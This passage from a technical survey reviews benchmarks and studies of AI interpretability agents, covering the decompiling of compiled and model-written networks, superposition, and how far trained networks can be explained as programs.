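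Agents that do run experiments can also get the right result for the wrong reason. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACED* with simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, rather than neural networks. In each, a hidden cause had reduced the output. The agent had about 25 controls and 15 experiments, and had to recommend a fix and explain the cause. Chen and colleagues graded the fix by simulating it, and graded the explanation separately.

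Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model newer than those in the HyVE study, found a working fix for 36.5% of the systems. On a smaller set, where it found working fixes at a similar rate, it got both the fix and the explanation right 17% of the time, so about half of its working fixes came with an explanation that failed the check. The published rates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra average 53% for the fix alone and 43% for both. Grading only the fix would overstate both models' understanding, Opus 5.5's more than Astra's.

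### Newer models on related tests

Newer models have superseded all three proprietary models that Khan and colleagues tested. There seem to be no published AgenticInterpBench scores for the newer models, so the best evidence about current agents comes from tests of similar skills.

In one test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its successor Sonnet 5.5 answered questions about hidden causal models after requesting data or running interventions. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.61 when it could write code to analyse the data. Sonnet 5.5's accuracy, measured with slightly different prompts, rose from 0.86 to 0.89 when it could do the same. If newer models are generally this much better at using code, they would probably lose fewer HyVE runs to code errors.

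Agents still seem to struggle to choose the right experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models at answering Chen and colleagues' ready-made questions, but it almost never repaired a failing production system, where it had to decide what to test. GPT-6 Astra did far better on repairs overall, but it fixed only 6% of the systems in which two independent causes each explained part of the loss. When two controls worked mainly in combination, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 61% of the time and Opus 5.5 only 3%. Agents face a similar problem with backup components in a trained network.

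Newer agents still misread their own measurements. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find features in Gemma-2-9B, a trained language model from Google. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. For each concept, the agent had to write test sentences and pick the best-matching feature out of 131,072.

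In one case the concept was text in Portuguese. Claude Opus 5 sensibly wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but then submitted a feature that responded more strongly to the English version (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). When Tan and colleagues strengthened that feature, the model produced no Portuguese. The same agent was more careful with another concept, rejecting a feature that seemed to represent cats after finding that it also responded to "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter".

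Across all 20 concepts, the best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 for finding features that respond selectively to the concept, close to the 98.92 for features chosen by experts. The best score for finding features that push the model's output towards the concept was 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the experts' features. As with HyVE, the agents were better at describing when something is active than at establishing what it causes. The experts' features are a reference point, and better ones may exist for some concepts.

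*Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) is the newest test with a known answer. It had an agent insert two or three bugs into each of 42 public trained networks, changing at most 3% of the weights. A second agent then had 25 minutes and 50 runs of the network to restore its performance, with no hint of the tampering. The ground truth covers only the bugs, since reversing them doesn't require knowing how the rest of the network works.

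GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% of the lost performance on average and solved 30 or 31 of the 42 problems. Most of the other 18 models recovered between 10% and 38%, though scores have risen quickly from one release to the next. The agents usually located the bugs, but they often undid a correct repair because it hadn't yet improved the score. When a network has several bugs, a correct repair may not improve the score until the agent has fixed the others.

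Gemini 4 Neon recovered 25% of the lost performance in the standard 25 minutes and 83% when given two hours. HyVE's limit of three hypotheses per component may similarly lower scores, particularly for a model that wastes attempts on code that doesn't run.

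## Turning constructed weights back into programs

HyVE starts from a list of the components that matter in a circuit and explains them one at a time. When a compiler or a person has constructed the network, it may be possible to recover the whole program from the weights. Both people and language models have done this, though the tidiness of such weights made it much easier.

### A decompiler trained on Tracr's output

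Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a neural network to translate the weights of Tracr-compiled transformers back into RASP programs (*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*). Their decompiler runs no experiments, so it isn't an interpretability agent.

Training it took about 533,000 pairs of programs and compiled transformers, so Thurnherr and Riesen generated the programs at random:

1. Start a pool of variables that contains only *tokens* and *indices*.
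2. Pick a RASP operation, favouring those that are common in handwritten programs, and choose its inputs from the pool.
3. Add the result to the pool and repeat.
4. Once the pool is large enough, start removing variables as operations use them. The last variable left is the program's output.

They discarded programs that Tracr couldn't compile correctly or took minutes to compile. The rest had 5 to 12 lines of code and compiled to between 8 and 42 weight matrices.

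The decompiler's design is based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. The encoder takes in the weight matrices, each flattened into a list of numbers and labelled with its shape, layer and function. The decoder generates the program using four symbols per line, one for the operation and three for its inputs.

Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs in two ways. It predicted each symbol after seeing either the correct program up to that point or its own output so far.

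| Result | Continuing the correct program | Continuing its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles without errors | 60% | 91% |
| Same outputs as the original program | 41% | 73% |

The paper's summary reports over 30% exact recoveries and over 70% functionally equivalent ones, but the two figures come from different tests. Only the second test resembles real use, because the first relies on the correct program, which nobody who needs a decompiler has. The decompiler probably does better on the last two measures in the second test because each line can build on its own earlier choices.

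Here too, matching outputs don't show that two programs use the same mechanism. In a sample of 10,000 generated programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 inputs, though only about 5% were exact duplicates. Some of the differences are harmless. In one case, the decompiler confused "take the absolute value" with "replace negative numbers with zero", but the variable was a count and could never be negative. Thurnherr and Riesen note that such programs may even compile to the same weights. Recompiling the recovered program and comparing its weights with the original weights would show which mismatches matter.

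The decompiler relies on regular patterns in Tracr's sparse matrices, which it can learn to associate with operations. Rotating the residual stream, as Lindner and colleagues suggest, would change the numbers in the matrices but not the program, and a decompiler trained only on the original layout would probably fail. Ordinary training produces dense weights without these patterns. Thurnherr and Riesen propose training the decompiler on compressed Tracr models as a step towards decompiling trained models.

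Size is another obstacle, because the decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the transformers it decompiles. The decompiled programs aren't easy to read either, since even one of 5 to 12 lines can take a person several minutes to understand.

### A hand-built network that computes MD5

In early 2025 the trading firm Jane Street published a neural network as a puzzle, with all its weights but almost no explanation. The network returned 0 for nearly every text, and solvers had to work out what it was for. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) dates the puzzle to February 2026, a year too late. PromptLayer's *2025-03-10* (2025) lists the model with a March 2025 date as its name.

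The network has 2,721 layers and accepts up to 55 characters. Jane Street describes how Alex, a student in his final year of university, solved it. He saw at once that all the weights were whole numbers, so somebody must have designed the network by hand. He began with the last two layers, which compare 16 numbers with 16 stored targets. For a number *v* and a target *t*, they compute

max(*v* − *t* − 1, 0) − 2 max(*v* − *t*, 0) + max(*v* − *t* + 1, 0).

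For whole numbers, this is 1 if *v* equals *t* and 0 otherwise. The network adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the total is positive only if all the numbers match their targets. Alex could read the targets from the weights, but he didn't know what the thousands of earlier layers did to the text.

He tried to have a constraint solver search for a matching input. The network was far too large for this, so he simplified it in ways that didn't change its output:

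- In about 1,500 layers, 80% of the neurons only passed a value on, so he merged each of them with the neuron it copied.
- He merged neurons that had identical inputs, and removed the cut-off at zero wherever a neuron could never go negative. Together with the first step, this reduced about 2 million neurons to 75,000.
- He worked out the largest value each neuron could reach. Many could only be 0 or 1, so he was able to restate the problem in 200,000 yes-or-no variables. After a day, a solver had cut these to 20,000, but it got no further.

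These simplifications are exact because the weights are whole numbers. In a trained network, hardly any neurons would be exact duplicates, so the first step would remove almost nothing.

Alex made progress again when he thought about the puzzle's designer. If search failed but a solution existed, the designer might have used a function that is deliberately hard to reverse. Hash functions, which turn a text into a number of fixed length, are the standard example. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical cycles, and he learned from ChatGPT that common hash functions work in blocks like these. He ran some text through the network and through several hash functions, and MD5 gave the same numbers as the network. After that he only had to try pairs of English words until one, "bitter lesson", produced the stored targets.

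### The bug in the MD5 network

Alex found that the network gave the wrong result for inputs longer than 32 characters, so a few matching outputs don't prove that it always computes MD5. He had an AI model write a correct version of MD5, recorded each variable's values, and searched the network for neurons that took the same values. He then followed long inputs through the network to the point where it diverged from the correct version.

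The mistake was in the first seven layers. MD5 uses the length of the text in bits, stored as a series of bytes. A byte can't hold a number above 255, so larger lengths carry over into the next byte. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits, so the first two bytes should be 128 and 1, since 128 + 256 = 384, but the network stored 384 and 0.

Alex spent two days on this because he thought the bug might be a deliberate clue. When he wrote to Jane Street, he learned that it was unintentional.

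If Jane Street had used the network to test interpretability agents, the answer key would presumably have been "computes MD5", which is wrong for about two-fifths of the input lengths the network accepts. An agent would have received full marks for stopping at MD5 and could have lost some for tracing the error. A hand-built network has no compiler to guarantee that it follows its specification, so an evaluator should check it against the specification over the full range of inputs, especially the longest ones.

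Recovering the password would be a poor test of understanding. The 2026 write-up did it in about 1.2 seconds by reading the targets from the last two layers and guessing phrases, without analysing the other 2,719 layers. The first guesses came from the essay "The Bitter Lesson", so the answer was probably also known in advance.

### Networks written by GPT-6 Astra

Building a network like Jane Street's by hand takes a lot of skilled work. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could write working networks itself. For three games from MinAtar, a miniature version of the Atari benchmark, the model produced all the weights in a single reply, without tools or a chance to test them.

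In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute. The table compares both sets of scores with those of networks that Takehi and colleagues trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Game | Written by Astra, original | Written by Astra, repeat | Trained by PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
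| Breakout | 517 | 457 | 25 |
| Asterix | 53 | 66 | 55 |
| Seaquest | 53 | 26 | 89 |

The large gap on Breakout is partly due to a weak baseline. Goworek and colleagues cite another team that reached a score of 679 with carefully tuned PPO, though its setup may have differed.

Astra also wrote a 1.5-million-weight network for 9×9 Go, this time with access to Python. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that the network won 54% to 55% of games against each of two small trained networks when Astra couldn't run it during construction, and 81% to 84% when Astra could run it up to 50 times.

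Astra could conceivably have remembered a Breakout network from its training data. To test this, Goworek and colleagues asked it for networks to play two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. The new networks averaged 515 on both. Astra's network for normal Breakout scored almost nothing on either version, so an ordinary Breakout network copied from memory wouldn't have worked.

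According to Maier, Astra first designs a program and then translates it into weights. Goworek and colleagues' tests of older models support this. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, could write a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but it couldn't express the strategy in weights, and its networks scored only about 31. Astra's networks, released two months later, keep between half and two-thirds of its programs' scores.

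### Decompiling the Breakout network

If Astra's network was a translated program, it should be possible to translate it back. Goworek and colleagues gave this task separately to Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5. Each received the weights, the architecture, and the game's rules and source code. They could use Python to analyse the weights, but the instructions forbade simulating the game or running any layer of the network. Another agent later checked that neither had broken these restrictions.

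Opus 5.5 finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games, the same as the network.

These tests compare only behaviour, but there is also good evidence that the programs describe the mechanism. The two models gave the same account of the individual units, and it matched the design Astra described when it wrote the network. Two units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Neither model found any connection to the bricks, so the network plays Breakout without using any information about them.

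When Goworek and colleagues withheld all information about the game, both models still wrote programs that reproduced the network's outputs, though they used more tokens. Both inferred that the inputs form a 10×10 grid, and Opus 5.5 also identified the ball and the paddle.

The weights help to explain why this was so easy.

| Network | Non-zero weights | Median size of those weights | Largest weight |
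|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained by PPO | Nearly all | 0.08 | Below 9 |

Astra's network has 20,486 weights, but only 815 are non-zero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. A reader can therefore follow every connection. A trained network of the same size would have about 25 times as many connections, most of them small, and the reader couldn't safely ignore any of them in advance.

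The size of the weights also affects how exactly a rule can describe a network. Weights in the hundreds make a unit switch fully on or fully off, so a rule such as "if the ball will land to the left, move left" can describe it exactly. The decision weights in Opus 5.5's network are about 3, and the rules recovered from it are exact only for positions that can occur in a real game. The rules recovered from Astra's network also hold for impossible positions.

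GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model that can't write a strong Breakout network, also decompiled Astra's network without an error. Astra and Opus 5.5 decompiled weak networks equally accurately, including one that scored 1 point, and reproduced the networks' mistakes. Decompiling a *trained* network is a different problem, although models also read trained weights in both reports.

### Programs in network form

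Breakout is a public game with a simple winning strategy. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) tested nine language models on 20 unpublished games that require skills such as planning a route through a maze or remembering hidden information. For each game, the model saw the source code and some of the levels, then had to write a network that could play the other levels.

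When the models had to use a fixed architecture with 57,289 parameters, Astra did best, solving new levels in 56% of attempts. Its Python programs succeeded in every attempt. The four strongest models did better when they could design the architecture themselves, with scores between 68% and 90%.

Lehmann examined 451 of these free-form networks and concluded that they are "programs in network form". Of their parameters, 93% are exactly zero, and 90% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. The networks also contain recognisable logic, such as computing "A and B" by multiplying two values that are each 0 or 1. Ordinary programs with the same limits on loops and computation succeeded in 91% of attempts, compared with 79% for the networks, so the network format made the task harder.

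The experiment's rules encouraged this style. The models had to design the weights, and Lehmann prohibited fitting them to data or searching for good values. But the pattern also appears outside these games. Lehmann rebuilt 21 transformers that another group's AI had written for language tasks, and 99% of their parameters were zero.

### Written networks as test cases

Goworek and colleagues suggest that networks written by language models could become test cases for interpretability methods, provided that the models learn to make the weights look more like trained ones. These test cases could be more varied than those written in RASP, which limits researchers to small operations on sequences. A language model can write a network for a game, an image or a newly invented task, and it can also describe what each unit is for.

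The descriptions would need checking before anyone used them as ground truth. Lehmann tested them in five strong networks by predicting the effect of disabling components that the writers had named. In one network, disabling what the writer called a flood fill, which spreads a signal across connected squares, reduced the success rate from 97% to 0. Of the 17 predictions, 14 were right. That is a good record for a designer's descriptions, but an answer key with the same error rate would mark some correct explanations wrong. A benchmark builder could run such ablations for every unit and drop the networks whose descriptions fail the test.

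A harder problem is that today's constructed networks are too easy to interpret. If several models can recover the entire Breakout program from its weights, we can't use that network to tell which model is the better investigator. More complicated games would help, but an agent could still exploit the zeros and round numbers in the weights.

Lehmann's results suggest that further training, an obvious way to make the weights messier, would destroy the mechanism. In a sample of 18 fixed-architecture networks, random noise of one ten-millionth of the weights' typical size reduced the success rate from 51% to 31%. Brief PPO training reduced it to 4%. Even a slightly less precise number format changed the decisions of 11 of 60 networks, so an agent experimenting in that format could be studying a network that behaves differently from the one in the answer key. When Lehmann asked three models for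 sturdier weights, two produced networks that tolerated about 10,000 times more noise, but PPO still ruined them. Training a fresh network to follow a written one, as SIIT does with compiled transformers, would avoid this fragility, though SIIT often fails too.

Tasks without a neat program may be more promising. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing it any images. The network combined detectors for strokes, loops and other shapes, and averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and a trained network of the same design gets 97%.

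The results are much better with feedback. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, could revise a digit-recognition network up to 50 times. After each attempt, Claude saw which digits the network had confused in a set of training images. Three runs reached 88.3% to 91.3% accuracy on new images. Claude started with hand-drawn templates and line detectors, then took measurements from the training images and used them to rebuild the part of the network that chooses the digit.

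The 50% network might be more useful than the Breakout one for testing an agent. A network can have a known mechanism without being good at its task, and here an agent would have to explain how the network's many imperfect detectors combine to produce both right answers and mistakes. That is closer to explaining a trained network, but a designer still chose and named the detectors.

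## How trained networks differ from compiled ones

A compiler chooses weights to carry out a program. Gradient descent only adjusts weights to reduce errors, so a trained network may not contain a program. An agent's score on compiled networks better predicts how well it will do on trained networks if trained networks often contain programs. Researchers have recovered short programs from many small trained transformers, but in January 2026 a trained network with 432 parameters still had no full explanation.

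### Three features in two dimensions

The simplest example of superposition has three features and two dimensions. Tracr would give each feature its own dimension, so it would need three. A trained network can instead use three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

**f**₁ = (1, 0), **f**₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), **f**₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Suppose each of three features is either on (1) or off (0), and the network stores the sum of the vectors for the features that are on. A later component reads a feature by taking the dot product of this sum with that feature's own vector. Each vector's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −1/2, so every other feature that is on adds −1/2 of interference to the reading. Replacing negative numbers with zero, as many networks do, removes the interference when only one feature is on.

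| Features on | Stored vector | Readings for 1, 2 and 3 | With negatives set to zero | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When all three features are on, the vectors cancel out, and the network can't distinguish this from having no features on.

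Without superposition, the network could store features 1 and 2 perfectly and ignore feature 3, for an error of 1 whenever feature 3 is on. If each feature is on with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average error is *p*. With superposition it is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) × 1/2 + *p*³ × 3 = 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³.

For features that are on 1% of the time, superposition gives an average error of about 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for ignoring feature 3. For features that are on half the time, ignoring feature 3 is slightly better, with an error of 0.50 compared with 0.56 for superposition. The two errors are equal when features are on about 46% of the time. Superposition is therefore better when features are sparse, and many features of text are, such as whether a sentence mentions Colorado.

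The trade improves with more dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially. But the calculation depends on the features being independent. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) that researchers have mostly studied superposition in this idealised setting. Real features are often correlated, as mentions of Paris and France are.

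### Weights that look meaningful but aren't

In a Tracr model, a non-zero weight means that a component reads or writes a particular variable. Superposition makes weights harder to interpret. If one component writes **f**₁ and a later one reads **f**₂, the effective weight between them is −1/2, even if the features are unrelated.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call a connection between two features an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two features that never occur together in real text can still have a large effective weight between them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, many of these weights went unused over millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together. To study interference weights, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer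 and scored each weight by how much it changes the output and whether the change helps.

An agent that learned to read programs from compiled weights would need to add a similar check to avoid reporting connections that play no part in the mechanism.

### Computation in superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* showed that networks can, in limited cases, compute with features in superposition. It proposed that trained networks may be noisily simulating much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron.

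A small construction illustrates how neurons can share work. Suppose a network has to run six separate circuits, each with two inputs of its own, and each circuit should output 1 if both its inputs are on. Normally each circuit would have its own neuron, which adds the two inputs, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with 0. But four neurons, A to D, are enough. They form six pairs, so each circuit can have a different pair. The network then works as follows:

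1. Each circuit sends its inputs to both of its neurons.
2. Each neuron adds up everything it receives, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with 0.
3. Each circuit's output adds its two neurons, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with 0.

If both inputs to circuit AB are on and all other inputs are off, neurons A and B are 1, while C and D are 0. Circuit AB outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Circuit AC shares only neuron A with circuit AB, so it outputs 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The other four circuits also output 0, so all six outputs are correct.

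As with storage, sharing neurons works only if the circuits are rarely active together. If both inputs are on for AB and for CD, all four neurons are 1 and every circuit outputs 1, so four of the six answers are wrong. The potential saving in neurons grows quickly with size, since 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. But each circuit still needs its own output unit here, so a deeper network would also have to pass the results on in superposition.

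This kind of construction could make harder test cases with known answers. A researcher could compile many small programs, assign them to shared neurons, and record which neurons each one uses. An agent that studied only circuit AB would describe neuron A's role correctly but incompletely, because disabling A also breaks AC and AD. InterpBench doesn't test for this, since each of its models performs a single task.

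The ground truth would also need to include the network's errors. Circuit AC outputs 1 when AB and CD are both active, and none of the six programs accounts for this. An agent that predicted this error would understand the network better than one that knew only the programs.

Compiled networks with superposition in their MLP neurons might be harder to interpret than trained ones. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer, but not in its MLP neurons. This is partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and partly because compression is more necessary in the stream. On this view, realistic test cases would let variables overlap in the stream, as the compressed Tracr models do, and give each neuron a clear role.

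### Mixed roles, backups and approximate answers

A neuron can also respond to several features without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons. For example, if two perpendicular features each lie at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, yet the features don't interfere. A Tracr model with a rotated residual stream has the same property. An agent that sees a neuron respond to two features therefore can't conclude that the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

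Larger components have more mixed roles. AgenticInterpBench gives each MLP layer in a circuit a single tag, such as "mapper". A single tag is reasonable for a network that performs one small task, but an MLP layer in a language model helps with every subject the model can write about.

Even a single direction in a language model may not have a fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a steering vector (a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) that produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered the model towards one task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated one. In the compiled running-fraction model, by contrast, the direction for *frac_prevs* encodes only the fraction. An agent accustomed to compiled models might test a direction at one strength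 and wrongly assume that it has the same meaning at others.

Trained networks also spread work over redundant components. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are one example, and factual knowledge seems to be another. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an agent could still interpret them, but disabling any one of them would reveal little. Tracr's models have no such redundancy, so tests on them never penalise an agent for only ablating components one at a time.

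Finally, a trained network, unlike a compiled one, may be right only most of the time, or may use a method that works only on inputs like its training data. A full explanation then has to account for the errors too.

### Turning trained transformers into programs

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tested whether ordinary training produces programs like the ones that Tracr compiles. Their method uses no interpretability agent. It turns a transformer into a very long program, then removes as much of it as possible:

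1. **Rewrite.** The program starts with two variables, the token and the position. Each route that information can take through the network becomes a separate variable, which still describes tokens or positions rather than arbitrary dimensions of the residual stream. For a head in the first layer, the attention scores split into four parts, because the current position and the position it attends to can each contribute their token or their place in the sequence.
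2. **Prune.** A training process learns which parts of the program it can switch off. It penalises both the number of parts kept and any change in the outputs.
3. **Simplify.** Where possible, the method replaces the remaining matrices and MLPs with standard operations from a library, such as "attend to the previous position".
4. **Check.** A program succeeds if it makes the same predictions as the transformer throughout the sequence on at least 90% of inputs. Huang and colleagues keep the shortest one that does.

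The rewritten program is exactly equivalent to the transformer only if a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalisation. This condition tends to hold approximately for the models that handle longer inputs.

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers, with one to four layers, on algorithmic tasks and formal languages. The algorithmic tasks included sorting, copying and counting. The formal languages were sets of strings that follow a rule, such as having balanced brackets, and the model had to predict which symbols could come next. They trained the models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested generalisation on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens.

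| Tasks | Handled longer inputs | Program recovered | Failed on longer inputs | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The method recovered a short program for 17 of the 22 tasks on which a model generalised and for none of the other six. In one task, finding the most frequent character in a string, the rewritten program had 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer model. Pruning reduced both to equivalent three-line programs that count how often each character occurs and choose the most frequent.

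The sorting model's program is less obvious. Given the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the model writes out 4, 9, 10, 15 one number at a time. At each step, a head attends most strongly to numbers slightly larger than the one just written. After 9, for example, it gives the most weight to 10 and less to 15. An MLP then selects the number with the most weight. After 15, no larger number remains, so the attention spreads out, which causes the MLP to end the list. Weiss and colleagues' handwritten RASP program sorts by counting instead.

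This is good evidence that gradient descent can find RASP-like programs, but it has two limits. Huang and colleagues kept the model that generalised best for each task, which favours neat mechanisms. They also checked the recovered programs on inputs of up to 150 tokens. A model could follow a simple rule up to 50 tokens and behave erratically beyond that, in which case no short program would match it over the full range. The link between generalisation and simple programs may therefore be weaker within the lengths used in training.

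Networks trained on the same task can also learn different programs. When the task was to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, one model used an MLP to store combinations of three symbols, while another used only attention. Several models learned to check balanced brackets by comparing how often each kind of bracket had occurred. Two of them weighted opening and closing brackets unequally, which made their programs more complicated. A grader therefore has to check that a trained network implements the textbook algorithm before using that algorithm as the answer key.

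These results make testing interpretability agents on compiled networks more relevant to small trained transformers that generalise well. The recovered programs could serve as answer keys for such transformers, although a program that disagrees with the network on up to 10% of inputs is not quite ground truth. Huang and colleagues think a simple RASP program is unlikely to be able to express a whole language model, but suggest that the model might contain small programs for particular tasks. Their copying program matches the "induction heads" that other researchers have found in language models. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

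### AlgZoo and the 432-parameter network

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026), from the research non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents trained networks that are very hard to explain even though they have only 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC spent the most time on recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read the sequence one number at a time and update a set of hidden neurons after each. The table covers the three networks that *AlgZoo* analyses in detail.

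| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Handmade version's accuracy | Understood in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons | No |

With only two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. The handmade network ends with max(*x*₁ − *x*₀, 0) in one neuron and max(*x*₀ − *x*₁, 0) in the other, so the active neuron indicates which number is smaller.

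The trained network only approximates this. For some inputs, its decision depends on the sign of *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,048. When the two inputs are nearly equal, this difference can lead to the wrong answer. From the weights, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

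ARC requires an explanation to support this kind of calculation. Someone who understands the network should be able to deduce its accuracy from the weights, without testing it on examples. For full understanding, the explanation also has to be economical. ARC counts the coincidences that an explanation takes from the weights without accounting for them, and measures them in bits. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. For the 10-parameter network, the total was about 40 bits:

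- 14 bits for the signs of the weights and the rough sizes of some of them
- 4 bits for checking which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger in four regions of the input space
- 22 bits for the near-equality of *a*₀ and *a*₁ in two other regions

ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation involved. Checking each region separately wouldn't work for a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

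In the 432-parameter network, ARC found approximate roles for five of the 16 neurons. One holds the largest positive number before the latest input, and another holds how much the latest input exceeds that number. After the inputs 3, 5 and 9, these neurons would hold about 5 and 4. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in its handmade version. The errors in its approximations also mattered more for more complex neurons. ARC could therefore describe part of the mechanism but couldn't use the description to calculate the network's accuracy efficiently.

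Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to interpret. GPT-6 Astra's Breakout network has almost 50 times as many weights as this one, yet two language models turned it back into a program within minutes. An agent's success on a written or compiled network is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a trained network, even a much smaller one.

ARC's results conflict less with those of Huang and colleagues than they first appear to, because the two groups use very different standards. Huang and colleagues accept a program that matches 90% of the network's answers, while ARC wants an explanation that predicts how often the network is wrong. ARC's account of the five neurons would probably score well on AgenticInterpBench, which requires a one-sentence description of each component.

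Huang and colleagues' networks work with discrete symbols and often have more capacity than their task needs. ARC's network instead receives continuous numbers, and it has only 16 neurons for a task that ARC's handmade version does with 22. Having too few neurons may force a network to use a less tidy method, though neither study tests this.

ARC's standard could also be used to grade agents on trained networks without an answer key. An evaluator could ask an agent for a method that calculates a network's accuracy from its weights, then compare the method's result with an estimate from random examples that uses the same amount of computation. ARC proposes averaging the error over many copies of the network with slightly altered weights, so that a lucky guess for one network doesn't count as success.

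### Cammarata's case that most neurons are readable

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that trained networks are much easier to understand than most researchers believe. He revisits early examples of neurons with unrelated roles, some of which he helped discover, and concludes that he and others misread them.

The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's report on the post (2026). DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) adds that fox faces and some rising flames also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes suppress it.

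Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's role expands step by step to related inputs. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of examples might think the neuron had two unrelated functions.

When a network has too few neurons, superposition should combine unrelated features in the same neurons, while recursive generalisation should leave each neuron with a broader version of one concept. DeepTech describes an experiment in which Cammarata reduced one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed loops, replaced those that had detected curves at particular angles. This supports Cammarata's recursive generalisation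 account for that layer, but it is weak evidence about the residual stream of a language model, where Linsefors expects most of the compression.

Cammarata gives preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He treats a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles have one main job, often with related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He cautions that the figures depend on how broadly one defines a job and whether one counts weak activations.

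Tests of the resulting explanations are encouraging, though less impressive than the 90% figure. For each of 200 randomly chosen neurons, an agent wrote new texts that should activate the neuron and similar texts that shouldn't. DeepTech reports that, for the explanations that could be properly tested, 76% of the texts that should activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the texts that shouldn't.

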